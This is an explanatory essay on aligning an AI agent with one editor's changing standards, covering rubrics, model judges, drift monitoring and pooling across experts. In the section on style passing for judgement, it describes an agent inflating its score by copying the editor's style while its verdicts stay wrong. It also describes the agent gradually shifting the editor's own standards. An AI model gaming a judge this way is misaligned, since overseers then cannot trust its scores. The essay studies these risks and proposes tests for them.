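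Correcting for measurement error makes the models look better, as *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* also found. In Kaufmann and Wittmann's analysis, the correction raised the advantage to 0.23 on a smaller set of studies. But the institute's measurements will be imperfect, so the uncorrected figure is probably the better guide to what it would gain.

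For an editor, a more serious limitation is that nearly all these studies had an outside answer to check against, such as whether a company went bankrupt. Only four of the 52 tasks used another person's judgement as the right answer, and on those the models' advantage was 0.03, with a very wide margin of error. Errors that readers find can partly serve as an outside answer for an editor's work, but there is none for whether "northern cities" is a fair description of a survey. On questions like that, the lens model can't show that a steadier version of the editor is better than the real one.

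### Should the agent copy her inconsistency?

In most cases the agent shouldn't reproduce the editor's random variation. Doing so makes it less accurate wherever there is an outside answer, and lowers its agreement with her even where there isn't, as the example of the short updates showed. To meet her standard, the agent should generally give the verdict she is most likely to give, rather than return one update in ten at random because she does.

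However, they first have to check that the variation is random. In the example, *R*ₛ is 0.8, so the formula explains 0.8², or 64 per cent, of the variation in her ratings. Suppose she rates the same reports again months later. If the two sets of ratings have a correlation of 0.64, the formula has captured everything stable about her judgement, and the rest is noise. If the correlation is 0.90, another 26 per cent of the variation comes from something she does consistently that the formula misses. A language model might learn that part from examples, because it isn't limited to adding up a few cues.

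She could depart from the formula consistently and still be wrong, and we can't always tell her aims from her errors by looking only at her choices. Where an outside answer exists, the institute can check whether the departures predict it. Otherwise, she can compare her own verdict with the steadier one, without being told which is which, and say which she would stand by. If she usually chooses the steadier verdict, the agent has a good reason to depart from her record.

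### Who writes the criteria?

All of this takes up the editor's time, so most developers have a language model do much of the marking against a rubric. The result then depends on who wrote the rubric. In their experiment with abstracts and charts, Wang and colleagues compared rubrics that a model wrote from the task instructions, rubrics that people wrote, and rubrics that a model revised during each session as the person made corrections. They used all three to mark first drafts from the agent that people had then gone on to revise, so a good rubric should have found plenty wrong:

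| Rubric | Average score, abstracts | Average score, charts |
|---|---|---|
| Written by a model | 98.3% | 88.7% |
| Revised during the session | 82.3% | 66.4% |

The abstracts met the model's own criteria almost perfectly before anyone had changed them. The revised rubrics caught about as many failures as people's rubrics did in the abstracts, but 17.9 per cent more in the charts. Wang and colleagues say in their summary that their rubrics catch 16.0 to 22.3 per cent more failures than those from models or people alone. Those two figures are the differences between the rows of the table, so they apply only to the comparison with models.

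The comparison also favours the revised rubrics, because they included criteria that people had added in response to faults in those same drafts. The drafts were therefore bound to fail some of them. The people's rubrics were general lists that had to cover all the tasks of one kind. The finished versions scored well on all three rubrics, which suggests that the revised ones weren't just harsh, but these versions came from the same sessions as the revised rubrics. A stricter test would be to mark new drafts with a rubric from earlier sessions and see whether it identified the faults that the person then corrected.

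Even so, the results fit what interviews with experts tend to show. When people describe good work in advance, they leave out things they would notice in a bad example. They may also change their criteria as they mark. The editor's rubric should therefore begin with drafts she has corrected, and she should read the criteria the model draws from them.

### Language models as judges

A language model can mark badly even with a good rubric. Zheng and colleagues, whose 2023 paper helped popularise language models as judges, reported that these models could favour the first of two answers, and longer answers over shorter ones. They also saw signs that models preferred their own answers. Wang and colleagues cite later work on the same problem in rubrics, where criteria written by a model tend to favour a model's solutions over ones a person would prefer.

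Some of these biases are easy to check for. The institute can have the judge mark each pair of notes twice, reversing the order the second time, and discard verdicts that change. It can check whether longer notes get higher marks when the editor doesn't think they are better. It can also use a judge model from a different company than the model that wrote the notes, although models trained on similar text may share some preferences.

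The most useful check is to compare the judge's marks with the expert's on the quality that matters most. In the tutoring experiment, GPT-4o's ratings agreed less well with the tutors' on usefulness than they did overall. The tutors had a fairly clear shared idea of what was useful, and GPT-4o's ratings reflected only part of it. Cho and colleagues measured the reliability of the tutors' average ratings, which for usefulness was 0.82 in both sets of replies, as high as for any quality they rated. For whether a reply sounded human, it was lower, at 0.64 and 0.58.

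### When style passes for judgement

A judge that can't see the difference between a sound verdict and a plausible one will be swayed by how the note sounds. Suppose 70 per cent of the agent's notes are acceptable to the editor. A model judge passes 95 per cent of those, but also 40 per cent of the unacceptable ones, so the agent's score is

0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.40 = 0.785.

Then the agent learns to write two-line notes with no greeting. Its verdicts don't change, but the bad notes now look like hers, and the judge passes 70 per cent of them instead of 40. The score rises nine points to 0.875, although the agent still sends authors just as many notes that she would reject.

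This is a realistic worry, since the agents in Wang and colleagues' study learned surface form much more readily than how to frame a problem. People can make the same mistake as a model judge. An editor who recognises her own phrases in a draft may read the rest less critically.

One way to test whether the judge puts the editor's style above the right verdict is to write four notes on each of twenty reports. Two notes give the verdict the editor endorses and two give the opposite, and each verdict appears once in her style and once in plain prose. If the judge gives higher marks to a wrong verdict in her style than to a right one in plain prose, the institute can't use that judge to test the agent's judgement.

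Another option is to rewrite all the notes in the same neutral prose before anyone marks them. This could remove information that matters, but an experiment by Park and colleagues suggests that the loss may be small. When they turned the interviews into bullet points that kept the facts but not the speaker's way of talking, accuracy on the survey questions fell only from 69.4 to 68.7 per cent. Survey answers differ greatly from editorial verdicts, though, so the editor should check some of the rewritten notes against the originals.

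Tone can also be part of the standard. The editor may consider a curt note to a first-time author a fault even if the verdict is right. The institute can therefore mark tone separately from verdicts. An agent that scores 95 per cent for tone and 70 per cent for verdicts can draft the editor's notes, but she still has to decide which reports go back.

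## What happens when the standards change?

A test shows how well the agent matched the editor on the day of the test. Suppose that in March she corrects 10 of every 100 notes it drafts, and in June she corrects 22. Any of four changes could explain the rise:

- Her standards. After an embarrassing retraction, she returns survey reports that she would have published in March.
- The cases. She corrects 6 per cent of the agent's notes on short updates and 26 per cent of its notes on full reports. In March, four fifths of the work was short updates, which gives 10 per cent overall. In June only one fifth was, which gives 22 per cent, although the agent handles each kind of report as well as before.
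- The model or its files. The supplier has replaced the model with a new version, or someone has rewritten a skill file and lost a rule.
- The marking. The institute's software has started to count a changed greeting as a correction.

Weber and Taneja propose a different response to each cause. If the expert's method has changed, the system should observe her more and add new examples. If the agent has got worse, it should go back to an earlier version while she reviews more of its work. If the criteria have changed, the institute should revise the rubric and recalculate the old scores. If the requests are of a new kind, the system should switch to another way of producing answers. The wrong response can do harm. For instance, going back to an earlier version after the expert has changed her mind restores the rules she abandoned. Weber and Taneja don't describe a test for telling the causes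 apart.

### Repeating old work

The institute could build such a test from thirty old reports, along with the agent's original notes and the marks they received. It would then repeat one part of the process at a time.

| What to repeat | What a difference suggests |
|---|---|
| The editor judges the old reports again without seeing her earlier verdicts | Her standards have changed |
| The agent writes new notes on the old reports | The model or its files have changed |
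| The marker marks the agent's old notes again | The marking has changed |

If none of these shows a difference, the cases have probably changed. The institute can check by comparing correction rates for the same type of report in March and June.

If the editor normally agrees with herself 82 per cent of the time, about five of the thirty verdicts will change by chance, so six changes are weak evidence that her standards have changed. They are stronger evidence if they all go the same way. When her standards are steady, a switch from "publish" to "return" is as likely as the reverse, provided the institute chose the reports without regard to her first verdicts. The chance of all six changes going the same way is then 1 in 32.

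*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) automates the check on the marker for companies that use a language model as judge. A supplier can change such a model without telling anyone, and a fall in scores then looks like a fall in the quality of the agent's work. Li keeps a fixed set of items with human marks and has the current judge re-mark one at regular intervals. A decline in the agent's new work can't affect these old items, so if the gap between the judge's marks and the human marks changes, the judge has changed.

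The method works like a series of bets. Let *g* be the gap, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and *g*₀ its average at the start. To test whether the judge has become more generous, the system starts with one unit of money and multiplies it after each reading by

1 + λ(*g* − *g*₀)

where λ is the size of the bet, chosen from earlier readings. If the judge hasn't changed, the expected amount stays at 1, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the monitoring lasts. If the judge starts to give every item 0.1 more on a scale from 0 to 1, *g* rises by 0.05. With λ at 1, the money grows by about 5 per cent per reading and passes 20 after 62 readings. Real marks vary more than this, and Li uses a higher threshold because the system tests several scores in both directions.

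In Li's experiments, this method identified a switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash as a change of judge in all 60 runs. It also correctly identified stricter marking instructions as the cause in 110 of 120 runs. The usual approach of repeating an ordinary significance test after each new reading raised a false alarm in 75 per cent of runs where nothing had changed. Li also found that a mild decline in one topic never showed up in the combined scores, but did when the system monitored each topic separately. An overall correction rate could hide a problem with the institute's survey reports in the same way.

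Because the human marks are fixed, Li's test can't detect a change in the editor's standards. If the institute updated the judge to follow her new standards, the test would raise an alarm even though the judge had become more accurate. She would need to re-mark some of the items from time to time.

Scores can also change because the rubric has grown. A draft that meets nine of ten criteria scores 90 per cent, but if the editor adds two criteria and the same draft fails both, it scores 75 per cent. In Wang and colleagues' study, rubrics changed from task to task, so a score from a person's third task isn't on the same scale as a score from their eighteenth.

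### When the cases change

*Experience With a Learning Personal Assistant* (Mitchell, Caruana and colleagues, 1994) describes the Calendar Apprentice, a program that learned how its user scheduled meetings. A change in a user's circumstances can look like a change in her preferences. For example, a professor might never hold meetings in the hour before a lecture. If her lectures move from Tuesday to Monday, a program that has learned "no meetings on Tuesday mornings" will be wrong from the first day of term, although her preference is the same. If it had learned the preference itself, it would only need the new timetable. If the program discards last autumn's records, it may also have to learn the same pattern again next autumn.

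Weber and Taneja's pilot of the Digital Apprentice tested a change of topic. It used an open collection of material on one professional methodology, with 40 to 60 prompts in each condition. A Qwen model wrote the answers, and a Gemma model scored them from 0 to 1 on six qualities, such as how well they fitted the professional's method and whether they gave a clear next step.

| Condition | Average score |
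|---|---|
| Plain retrieval from the collection | 0.717 |
| Retrieval, choosing the best of several answers | 0.780 |
| Retrieval, combining answers with different strengths | 0.803 |
| After structured onboarding | 0.957 |
| The same onboarded policy on a new topic | 0.930 |
| New topic, after switching to combined answers | 0.957 |

During onboarding, the system turned the raw material into descriptions of method and style. On the new topic, these descriptions still worked well for method, voice and use of sources, but the score for a clear next step was only 0.770. The system then wrote several answers with different framings, such as advising or challenging, and combined those with different strengths. This raised the next-step score to 0.905, which accounts for most of the recovery in the average.

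Pheo, the company behind the system, ran the pilot on one collection and reported no confidence intervals. The judge's scores also influenced which answers were used, so some of the gain may just reflect the judge model's preferences. Scoring each quality separately was still useful, since a drop of 0.027 in the average would have been easy to ignore. The pilot didn't test a change in the professional's standards, so it provides no evidence that the system can recognise one.

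### When the files go out of date

A skill file can become wrong even if nobody edits it. *SoK* warned in February 2026 that changes in tools, data formats or surrounding work could undermine a correct file, and that few systems checked for this in advance. The agent may get no error message and keep following the old instructions.

*Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (Fan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) introduces a monitor called SkillGuard that looks for such changes. It first identifies which details a file depends on. For example, the release of version 3 of a program may matter if the instructions require version 2, but not if a comment merely mentions version 2. SkillGuard raised no false alarms in 599 cases where nothing relevant had changed, and with the best model it caught 76 per cent of known problems. A simpler monitor that checked every detail had a false-alarm rate of 40 per cent.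 When SkillGuard identified the failed assumption, a model fixed 78 per cent of files in one attempt, compared with 10 per cent when it was told only that the file was out of date.

Repairs are harder when a change affects many files at once. Duan, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Repo2Skill-Evo*, gave six agents sets of skill files for 57 software projects, together with the official code changes in a later release. There were 105 releases in all, each of which had made part of the files obsolete (a median of 92 lines). The agents had to change the obsolete lines and leave the others alone. Duan and colleagues scored them with

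F₁ = 2 × (obsolete lines changed) / (all obsolete lines + all lines changed).

An agent that changes 30 lines, including 15 of the 20 that are obsolete, scores 2 × 15 / (20 + 30), or 60 per cent. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest average score, 69.7 per cent, and MiniMax-M2.5 had the lowest, 29.9 per cent. GPT-5.4 changed the largest share of the obsolete lines, 74.6 per cent, but also rewrote many lines that were still correct. MiniMax-M2.5 changed only 22.6 per cent of the obsolete lines. On the 20 hardest releases, telling the agents which files were affected raised the average score from 32.8 to 45.0 per cent, so finding the right file was only part of the difficulty.

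Duan and colleagues chose releases that had made files obsolete, so their results don't show how often releases do this. An editor's files should also change more slowly than software. But her title rule requires the agent to open the methods appendix, and if the institute moves its methods to a separate web page, the agent may not find the information it needs. A monitor like SkillGuard could in principle detect that the appendix has gone, but not that the editor has become stricter about the phrase "northern cities", because only her judgment has changed. To catch that change, the institute needs a date on each rule and a recent decision to compare the rule with.

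### How marking changes the criteria

People can also change their standards while applying them. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar et al., 2024) calls this criteria drift. The paper presents EvalGen, a tool in which a language model suggests criteria and writes checks for them while the user marks examples as good or bad. The tool then keeps the checks that agree best with the user's marks.

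Nine people with experience building language-model systems tried it for up to 40 minutes. Most used the supplied task, in which GPT-3.5 had picked out the well-known people, organisations and other names in 100 tweets. Five participants wanted to add criteria after seeing new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two had a rule that every item the model picked out should be a proper noun, and at first they failed any answer that broke it. After seeing how much the answers varied, both decided it was enough for most of the items to be proper nouns.

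One of the two also twice gave bad marks to answers he or she didn't think were bad, to stay consistent with earlier marks. Consistent marks can therefore hide a change of mind. If the editor returns a report in June only because she returned a similar one in March, the agent will learn a standard she no longer holds.

Shankar and colleagues doubt that people's criteria would settle with more time, because the criteria depend on the outputs people see. That seems too strong for an editor who has judged reports for years, since the study's participants were new to the task and had less than an hour. But an agent's drafts may have faults she has never seen in a human author's work, and she will need new criteria for those.

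When the editor relaxes a rule from "all" to "most", she may have discovered what she wanted, or she may have lowered her standards to suit the agent. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) reports that domain experts and ordinary users both changed their criteria after seeing outputs, and raises the question of how far they were reacting to those particular outputs. To help tell which has happened, the editor could apply her relaxed rule to reports by human authors. If she accepts the same fault from them, the new rule is probably her standard, but if she accepts it only from the agent, she may just be tired of correcting it.

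A newer tool, Attune, works out scoring criteria from examples instead of asking for them in advance. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) explains that Attune also looks for what separates one score from the next, because a rule that fits a few cases may fail on the rest. The editor could similarly compare the reports she returned in June with those she published in March and look for a difference that explains all her decisions.

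### Tracking changes in past decisions

Past decisions can also show when someone's priorities changed. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning looks for one set of weights on those priorities that explains all the choices. *Inverse Contextual Bandits* (Hüyük, Jarrett and van der Schaar, 2021) lets the weights change over time. A contextual bandit is a problem in which someone repeatedly sees a situation, makes a choice and learns from the result. In the inverse problem, an observer sees only the situations and choices, and has to infer which choices the person believed were worth making at each point.

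One version of their method assumes that beliefs usually change gradually. If β_t holds the person's average weights at time *t*, then

P(*a* | *x*_t, ρ_t) ∝ exp(α ρ_t · *x*_t[*a*]),  ρ_t ~ N(β_t, Σ_P),  β_t − β_(t−1) ~ N(0, Σ_B)

Here *x*_t[*a*] lists the features of option *a*, and ρ_t holds the weights behind a single choice and varies around β_t. α controls how reliably the person chooses the better option. Σ_B makes large jumps in the person's weights unlikely, so each decision also provides information about the weights just before and after it.

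Hüyük and colleagues applied this to American records of liver transplants from 1995 to 2020, using eight features of the patients and organs. In 2000, two blood measurements, creatinine and INR, had the least influence on who received a liver. Their influence rose during the 2000s, fell towards the end of the decade, and rose again from 2015. The researchers gave the method no information about policy, but these changes match the policy history. In 2002 a new severity score, MELD, gave both measurements a lot of weight. Doctors then increasingly used exceptions to the score, and in 2015 the authorities capped them.

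The match is encouraging, though the researchers made it after seeing the results. Bilirubin, a third component of MELD, didn't become more important until 2008, and they can only suggest why. The records also combine the decisions of many doctors working under national rules. A change in an editor's verdicts might similarly come from a new institute policy that she disagrees with.

In tests with simulated decision-makers, Hüyük and colleagues knew the true weights and could measure the error in their estimates (lower is better):

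| Method | Priorities never change | Sudden change | Steady change |
|---|---|---|---|
| One set of weights for all decisions | 0.252 | 0.262 | 0.165 |
| Five periods, each analysed separately | 0.294 | 0.333 | 0.289 |
| Ten periods, each analysed separately | 0.424 | 0.398 | 0.386 |
| Weights that change gradually | 0.201 | 0.150 | 0.134 |

Splitting the record into periods worked worse than assuming nothing had changed, because each period contained too few decisions. An institute with two hundred verdicts should therefore be wary of retraining its agent on only the latest twenty. The gradual method did well even when the change was sudden.

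Hüyük and colleagues say that their method describes how people effectively behave, not what they really intend. In the earlier example of the forty reports, the editor returned half of those with one unsupported claim. If she now returned three quarters of them, the trade-off formula would give unsupported claims twice as much weight as before. But she might care no more about such claims than she used to, and just notice three quarters of them instead of half.

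### Does the agent change the editor?

Working with the agent may itself change the editor's standards. Wang and colleagues cite 2026 research by Abdulhai and others on model output that drifts away from users' original opinions. That drift is a problem with the text and doesn't show that the users changed their minds. The two people who relaxed their rule about proper nouns are more relevant, because seeing a model's answers did affect what they would accept. But two people are a small sample, and their new rule may have been better than the old one.

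Even a small influence could build up. Suppose the editor wants at least 600 respondents before a title makes a claim about the whole country, while the agent's drafts treat 300 as enough. Each month, she moves a tenth of the way towards the agent's standard. If the agent never learns from her, her minimum will fall to about 385 after a year. If the agent also moves halfway towards her each month, they will settle at 550. (The rates are invented.) In both cases they agree more often over time, so you can't tell from a rising fidelity score which of them has moved.

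The institute can look for this by having her judge some reports before she sees the agent's draft, then comparing those verdicts with ones she gave before she had the agent. It would also help if a colleague who doesn't use the agent judged the same reports. If both have become more lenient, the field or the institute's policy may have changed. If only the editor has, the agent is a more likely cause, although a single colleague provides only a weak comparison.

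### Which version of her should the agent follow?

When an editor's recent corrections conflict with the skill file she approved, the agent could follow the file, the corrections, or what she would decide after comparing the two. Following the file ignores anything she has learned since approving it. If the agent follows every recent correction, the ones she makes in a bad week after a retraction could replace rules that took years to form.

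A reasonable compromise is for the agent to apply each correction to the report she made it on, but to change a lasting rule only after she has seen what the change would do. If she returns three national surveys in the week after the retraction, the agent can show her four similar reports that she published last year and ask whether she would now return those too. She might say yes to two of them, which would give the agent a much better idea of the new limit than the three returns alone. Until she decides, the agent can send her any report that the old and new rules would treat differently. If that happens with 8 per cent of reports, she has 8 extra decisions to make for every 100.

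The agent should also consider her reason for changing a rule. A change in the national statistics office's guidance is a reason she could give an author, and it would justify a new rule even if she first heard about the guidance from the agent. It isn't enough that the agent's drafts always come out that way. If she has no reason she could give an author, the agent could keep the old rule for now and ask her again in a month, by having her judge a few reports before she sees its drafts.

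Shankar and colleagues compare changing criteria with the work of courts, where new cases keep arriving and the standard is never fully settled. Courts usually explain why they depart from an earlier decision, and the editor can explain her own change in one line of her file: "From 12 June, return national claims based on fewer than 800 respondents, because of the retraction in May. Review in September."

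## Do one person's standards hold for new tasks and other people?

Even an agent that keeps up with the editor's current standards will sometimes face work or people her records don't cover, such as the interactive map or the second editor who covers her leave. For the map, the agent has to apply her standards to something she has never judged, and she can correct its mistakes. The second editor has his own standards, so an agent that follows hers perfectly could still fail to meet his.

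### New work for the same person

After each person had finished the original 20 tasks, Wang and colleagues had each adapted agent work alone on 30 more abstracts or charts, for papers it hadn't seen. The first two columns of scores show how many criteria the agents' work met. The last two show the gain as a share of the criteria that the unadapted agent failed.

| What adapted | Task | Unadapted agent, new tasks | Adapted agent, new tasks | Failures removed, new tasks | Failures removed, original tasks |
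|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context | Abstracts | 90.2% | 93.5% | 34% | 20% |
| Context | Charts | 89.9% | 92.1% | 22% | 43% |
| Weights | Abstracts | 88.0% | 93.0% | 42% | 22% |
| Weights | Charts | 86.2% | 91.2% | 36% | 39% |

All four gains on the new tasks were statistically significant, though the ranges given for them in the paper's introduction don't match its table. For charts, the gains in points were much smaller than on the original tasks. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because charts vary a lot and the agents needed to see more kinds. That may be true of the context-adapted agents, which removed only half as large a share of the failures as they did on the original tasks. The weight-adapted agents removed nearly the same share, so their gain shrank mainly because the unadapted agent failed less often on the new charts.

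It may have had fewer failures partly because of how the researchers obtained the criteria. Claude Sonnet 4.6 summarised each person's earlier rubrics, then wrote criteria for every new task that covered both this summary and a general list the person had written. Nobody worked on the new tasks and complained about the results. The scores therefore measure whether an agent still follows a person's old criteria when the paper changes, but not whether the person would have wanted something different for the new paper. Participants in Shankar and colleagues' study often changed their criteria when they saw new outputs.

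The new tasks also stayed within the same two domains. Agents that had learned to write abstracts wrote more abstracts, not grant proposals. For the editor's agent, the equivalent would be going from a report on rents to a report on wages.

The interactive map is a bigger change. Some of her standards clearly carry over, since colouring in counties where nobody collected data is the same mistake as overstating the findings in a title. But she has no rule about how far readers should be able to zoom in, and if they zoom in far enough, data from six households will represent a whole neighbourhood. Before she sees the first map, the agent could list which of her criteria it applied and which features of the map none of them covers, so that she knows what to check.

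### Lending the agent to a colleague

An agent trained on one person could help another if the two want many of the same things. To measure how much people's standards overlap, Wang and colleagues used a language model to compare different people's rubrics for the same task. They called a criterion shared if more than 60 per cent of the other people's rubrics covered it. By this definition, about 69 per cent of criteria were shared overall, with 67.9 per cent for abstracts and 70.7 per cent for charts.

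A criterion could be quite common and still count as personal, for example if the editor had four colleagues and two of them shared it. The 69 per cent may also overstate how far people agree, because every rubric began as a list written by a model. A criterion that nobody bothered to delete would appear in every rubric.

The adapted agents improved on both kinds of criteria, though more on the personal ones:

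| What adapted | Task | Gain on shared criteria (points) | Gain on personal criteria (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | Abstracts | 0.3 | 6.2 |
| Context | Charts | 6.1 | 19.6 |
| Weights | Abstracts | 1.9 | 9.4 |
| Weights | Charts | 8.8 | 13.8 |

Wang and colleagues say the gains on shared criteria generalise across users, but they marked each agent against its own user's rubrics and report no test of one person's agent working for somebody else. The second person would have personal criteria too, and the agent might break them by following the first person's habits.

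We can roughly estimate how much that would matter by assuming that the second person gets the same gain on shared criteria as the first. For charts, shared criteria make up 70.7 per cent of the total, so a context-adapted agent's 6.1-point gain on them would add 4.3 points overall. The agent would still help the second person unless it lost about 15 points on their personal criteria, which make up the other 29.3 per cent. For abstracts, shared criteria would add only 0.2 points overall, so losing one point on personal criteria would leave the second person worse off than with an unadapted agent.

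### One physician's model on another's patients

Researchers in radiotherapy have tested this more directly. Before treatment, a physician outlines on a scan the area that should receive radiation. When a surgeon has already removed the prostate, there is no visible tumour, so the outline has to cover any cancer cells that may remain. Experienced physicians draw this outline differently from one another even when they follow the same guideline.

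Balagopal, Morgan and colleagues (2021), in *PSA-Net*, studied the outlines of 373 patients treated by four physicians at a medical centre in Dallas. A program that saw only the scan and the outline named the right physician 87 per cent of the time. The researchers then trained models to draw outlines, and scored how well they matched the physician's own with the Dice coefficient:

D = 2 × (volume inside both outlines) / (volume of the first + volume of the second)

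Identical outlines score 100 per cent. Two outlines that each enclose 100 cubic centimetres and have 85 in common score 85 per cent.

| Physician | Model trained on everyone's patients | Model trained on this physician's patients | Everyone's model, fine-tuned on this physician | Model with shared and personal parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.7% | 80.8% | 88.4% | 89.2% |
| 2 | 83.6% | 82.7% | 80.8% | 85.4% |
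| 3 | 86.5% | 75.6% | 83.4% | 86.7% |
| 4 | 81.6% | 80.3% | 85.5% | 87.7% |

For all four physicians, a model trained only on their own patients predicted their outlines less well than one trained on every physician's patients. The same was true of chess players with only 1,000 games. The best model had one part that learned from all the patients and a separate part for each physician that learned only from that physician's patients. It beat the model trained on all patients together by 2.4 points on average, although the difference for Physician 3 was not significant.

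Balagopal and colleagues also tried the pooled Dallas model on patients from the Mayo Clinic in Arizona. Physicians there used the same guideline but drew smaller areas near the front of the pelvis. The model's score fell to 70.1 per cent on 30 test patients, and outlines acceptable in Dallas were unacceptable at Mayo. After the researchers added a part to the model for the Mayo physician who had treated those patients, the score rose to 87.7 per cent.

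Yan, Kehayias and colleagues (2024), in *Edge roughness quantifies impact of physician variation on training and performance*, tested models trained on a single physician's cases on cases from the whole group. The models outlined the oesophagus, which radiotherapy should avoid. A model trained on 35 of one physician's cases scored 67.1 per cent, and one trained on 36 of another's scored 58.5 per cent. A model trained on seven physicians' cases scored 73.7 per cent, and it matched those two physicians' outlines better than their own models did. *Clinical validation of deep learning algorithms for radiotherapy targeting*, a lung tumour study, also reports that performance fell when testing moved from one expert's cases to several experts', possibly because of physicians' preferences.

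A new person may need to supply only a few examples. *Prior guided deep difference meta-learner for fast adaptation to stylized segmentation* (Nguyen, Balagopal and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that compares a general model's outlines with a clinician's corrected versions and applies the difference to the next patient, without further training. With three corrected patients, average scores on six unfamiliar styles rose from a range of 46.3 to 78.6 per cent to a range of 68.1 to 84.4 per cent. Three of these styles were simulated, and the other three involved outlining only part of an organ, which is a clearer difference than most in editorial judgement. Still, the second editor could similarly correct the agent's first few notes before the agent relies on the first editor's rules.

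A second professional might even do better starting with an agent that has learned nothing about the first. Balagopal and colleagues mention an earlier study in which physicians slightly preferred their own outlines to a model's, but clearly preferred the model's to another physician's.

### Expertise, taste or error?

Suppose the editor sends back national claims based on fewer than 800 respondents, while her colleagues accept 500. If she knows something they don't, another editor's agent should keep her rule. If the rule is a matter of taste, that editor should use his own. If the rule is a mistake, perhaps her own agent shouldn't follow it either.

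Researchers treat such departures very differently. Wang and colleagues regard individual expertise as the ways a professional departs from the average. Balagopal and colleagues would give every experienced physician's judgement equal weight unless there is evidence against it. Yan and colleagues recommend filtering out some of the variation before training. One of their physicians drew outlines of the oesophagus that shifted from slice to slice, although the real organ is smooth. Without that physician's cases, the average score didn't change significantly, but the number of very poor results (40 per cent or below) fell from seven to four out of 394.

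Yan and colleagues think that some of the jaggedness in the outlines, which looks like an error, comes from how physicians use smoothing software and may make little difference to patients. They also found that some physicians often outlined only part of the oesophagus. This is sensible for certain treatments, because only the part near the tumour matters. A physician who treats more of those patients will seem to have an unusual style, even though the difference is in the cases.

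Consistency can't settle the question, since the editor may be consistently wrong. What matters is whether her departures lead to better results.

Balagopal and colleagues looked for such evidence in the records of 199 patients, with a median follow-up of 4.3 years. They found no significant differences between the four physicians' patients in recurrence, spread of the cancer or serious side effects, and concluded that there was no compelling reason to make the physicians draw uniform outlines. But only 37 patients showed signs of recurrence. A study would need about 250 patients per physician to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between recurrence rates of 15 and 25 per cent, and the busiest physician here had 76. The groups of patients also differed in ways that affect recurrence, such as the radiation dose.

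Four of the five serious bowel complications were in Physician 2's patients. If all four physicians were equally safe, one of them would still have at least four of the five about 12 per cent of the time. So the data show neither that the styles are equally good nor that any of them is harmful.

An institute could test its editor more fairly by having her judge 200 reports that her colleagues published two or three years ago, without knowing which ones later needed a correction. Reports she has returned herself can't be used, because nobody knows what would have happened if she had published them. Suppose she would have returned 40 of the 200. If 8 of those 40 needed a correction (20 per cent), compared with 8 of the other 160 (5 per cent), she would have been noticing faults that her colleagues missed.

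Whether she should return the reports depends on how much harm those faults would do. In the earlier example of a reward function, publishing was worthwhile only if the chance of a serious flaw was below one in ten. If the corrections were for flaws of that kind, she would be right to return the 40 reports and publish the 160. If both groups had needed corrections equally often, her extra strictness would have delayed 40 reports without singling out the ones with errors.

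Some choices may make no difference to outcomes. For example, readers may understand a report equally well whether each caveat is beside its claim or at the end. The choice is then a matter of taste, and the agent should follow the preference of the editor responsible for the report.

### When pooling helps

Pooling works well when experts have the same aim and make different mistakes. Suppose the agent wants to estimate the smallest sample an editor will accept for a national claim. Each of her decisions gives a rough reading of it, with a typical error of σ. If the agent averages *n* of her decisions, the expected squared error is σ²/*n*. If it averages *N* of her colleagues' decisions, the expected squared error is

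σ²/*N* + *d*²

where *d* is the difference between her standard and theirs. Let σ be 200 respondents. With only 10 of her decisions and 100 of theirs, the agent does better to use theirs if *d* is less than 60. But if she wants 800 respondents and they want 500, even one of her decisions is a better guide than all 100 of theirs.

Novices have the most to gain from a standard pooled from many workers because they have few working methods of their own to lose. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer-support workers as their company introduced an AI assistant that had learned from many workers' conversations. On average, workers with the assistant resolved 15 per cent more issues per hour. Less experienced and less skilled workers improved in both speed and quality, while the most experienced and skilled workers became slightly faster but their quality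 fell slightly. Their 2023 working paper on the same study put the gain for novice and low-skilled workers at 34 per cent and reported suggestive evidence that the assistant spread the practices of more able colleagues.

The small fall in quality among the best workers may have come from the assistant interrupting them rather than pulling them towards an average method. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment at Alibaba, found that AI assistance disrupted top performers' workflow. The assistance also improved how workers dealt with customers, but not how well they resolved the underlying problems. Similarly, an agent could make every note from the institute more polite without improving the verdicts.

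### When pooling erases a method

Wang and colleagues tried three ways of combining what agents had learned from different people. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4.6 merged everyone's memory and skill files. In the second, the researchers trained one model on everyone's sessions, and in the third, they averaged the adapters they had trained separately for each person. The table shows the change in scores on the new tasks, in points, compared with an unadapted agent:

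| Method | Abstracts, shared | Abstracts, personal | Abstracts, overall | Charts, shared | Charts, personal | Charts, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merged files | −4.4 | 1.3 | −2.7 | 2.9 | −0.5 | 1.1 |
| One model for everyone | −4.7 | 3.5 | −2.3 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| Averaged adapters | 0.0 | 3.2 | 1.0 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 3.1 |

All three methods helped with charts, but two of them made abstracts worse. For abstracts, the agents got worse or didn't change on shared criteria, though they should have improved most on these if merging had simply kept what people agreed on and dropped their quirks. Wang and colleagues point out that the unadapted agent already wrote good abstracts, which left less room for improvement, and that the sessions came from people whose agents weren't learning as they went. The second reason applies equally to charts, so it can't explain the difference between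 the two tasks.

Rules that work in one person's method can also do harm when combined with another person's rules. Suppose the first editor lets a weak finding stay in the text as long as the title doesn't mention it. The second editor lets authors put any finding in the title, because he makes them remove weak findings from the whole report. If the institute gives the agent both permissions, it could publish a report with a weak finding in its title, which neither editor would allow.

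Averaging has similar problems. If one physician includes a structure in the treatment area and another leaves it out, an outline through the middle may be wrong for both. The institute should therefore keep together rules that depend on each other, and record when each set applies. *KUPAS MASTER* describes a version of this in which organisational libraries keep alternatives for different contexts separate and flag disagreements for review.

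Harvard Business Review recommends taking a small panel of experienced people through realistic cases, treating quick agreement as a sign of clear policy and disagreement as a sign of judgement worth recording. The method is untested, and quick agreement could also mean that everyone shares the same mistake. But the exercise would give the institute a sensible first division between a common file of rules that all its editors accept and a personal file for each editor.

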